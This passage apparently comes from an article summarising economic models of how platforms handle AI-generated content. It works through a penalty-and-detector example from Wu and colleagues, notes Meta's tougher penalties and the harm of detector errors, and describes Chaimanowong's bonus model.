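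This example uses the paper's illustrative settings (*r* = 0.3, *c* = 0.5, *β* = 0.6 and *k* = 0.8) and assumes that AI matches human quality at 40% of the cost. If viewers value AI work half as much when it is labelled, a creator would get a payoff of 0.20 from working by hand, 0.15 from declaring AI use and 0.25 from hiding it. Without a penalty, the creator would hide it. A penalty of about 0.17 reduces the payoff from hiding to 0.18, so the creator would work by hand instead.

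At that penalty, no creator hides their use of AI. Compared with relying on the detector alone, the penalty reduces the share of creators who use AI from 71% to 43%, raises the platform's income by about 7%, and leaves creators as a group about 14% worse off.

Wu and colleagues find that the rule is profitable for the platform only when AI's quality and its cost advantage are both moderate. If AI is poor or saves little, the rule mostly discourages creators from using it without improving what viewers get. If AI is very good, labels make viewers undervalue work they would otherwise enjoy. As AI improves, the most profitable penalty falls from strict to mild to none. The rule always reduces undeclared AI content, but it raises average quality only while AI work is worse than human work.

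Meta did the opposite, toughening its penalties in 2026 as generators improved. This may be because viewers still strongly dislike AI content, or because Meta cares about things the model omits, such as new laws and the harm that convincing fakes do to people who never use the platform. The model measures what is profitable for a platform, so it doesn't show that dropping penalties would make the public better off.

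The model also assumes that when the detector wrongly flags human work, the creator appeals, wins and loses nothing. This is harder to accept, because creators on YouTube and Instagram have waited days or months for such corrections, and some never got them. Adding these losses to the model would make detection less attractive under both policies.

In Chaimanowong's model, the platform pays a bonus for especially valuable items, whether or not people used AI to make them, so it needs no AI detector. The bonus increases both the amount of human work and the platform's profit. It works partly because people who use AI in the model get a random item, usually on a crowded topic, while people working by hand can choose to fill a gap. But real AI users can ask for whatever the bonus rewards. Both models also limit each creator to one item, so neither covers a publisher who makes a hundred thousand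 items.
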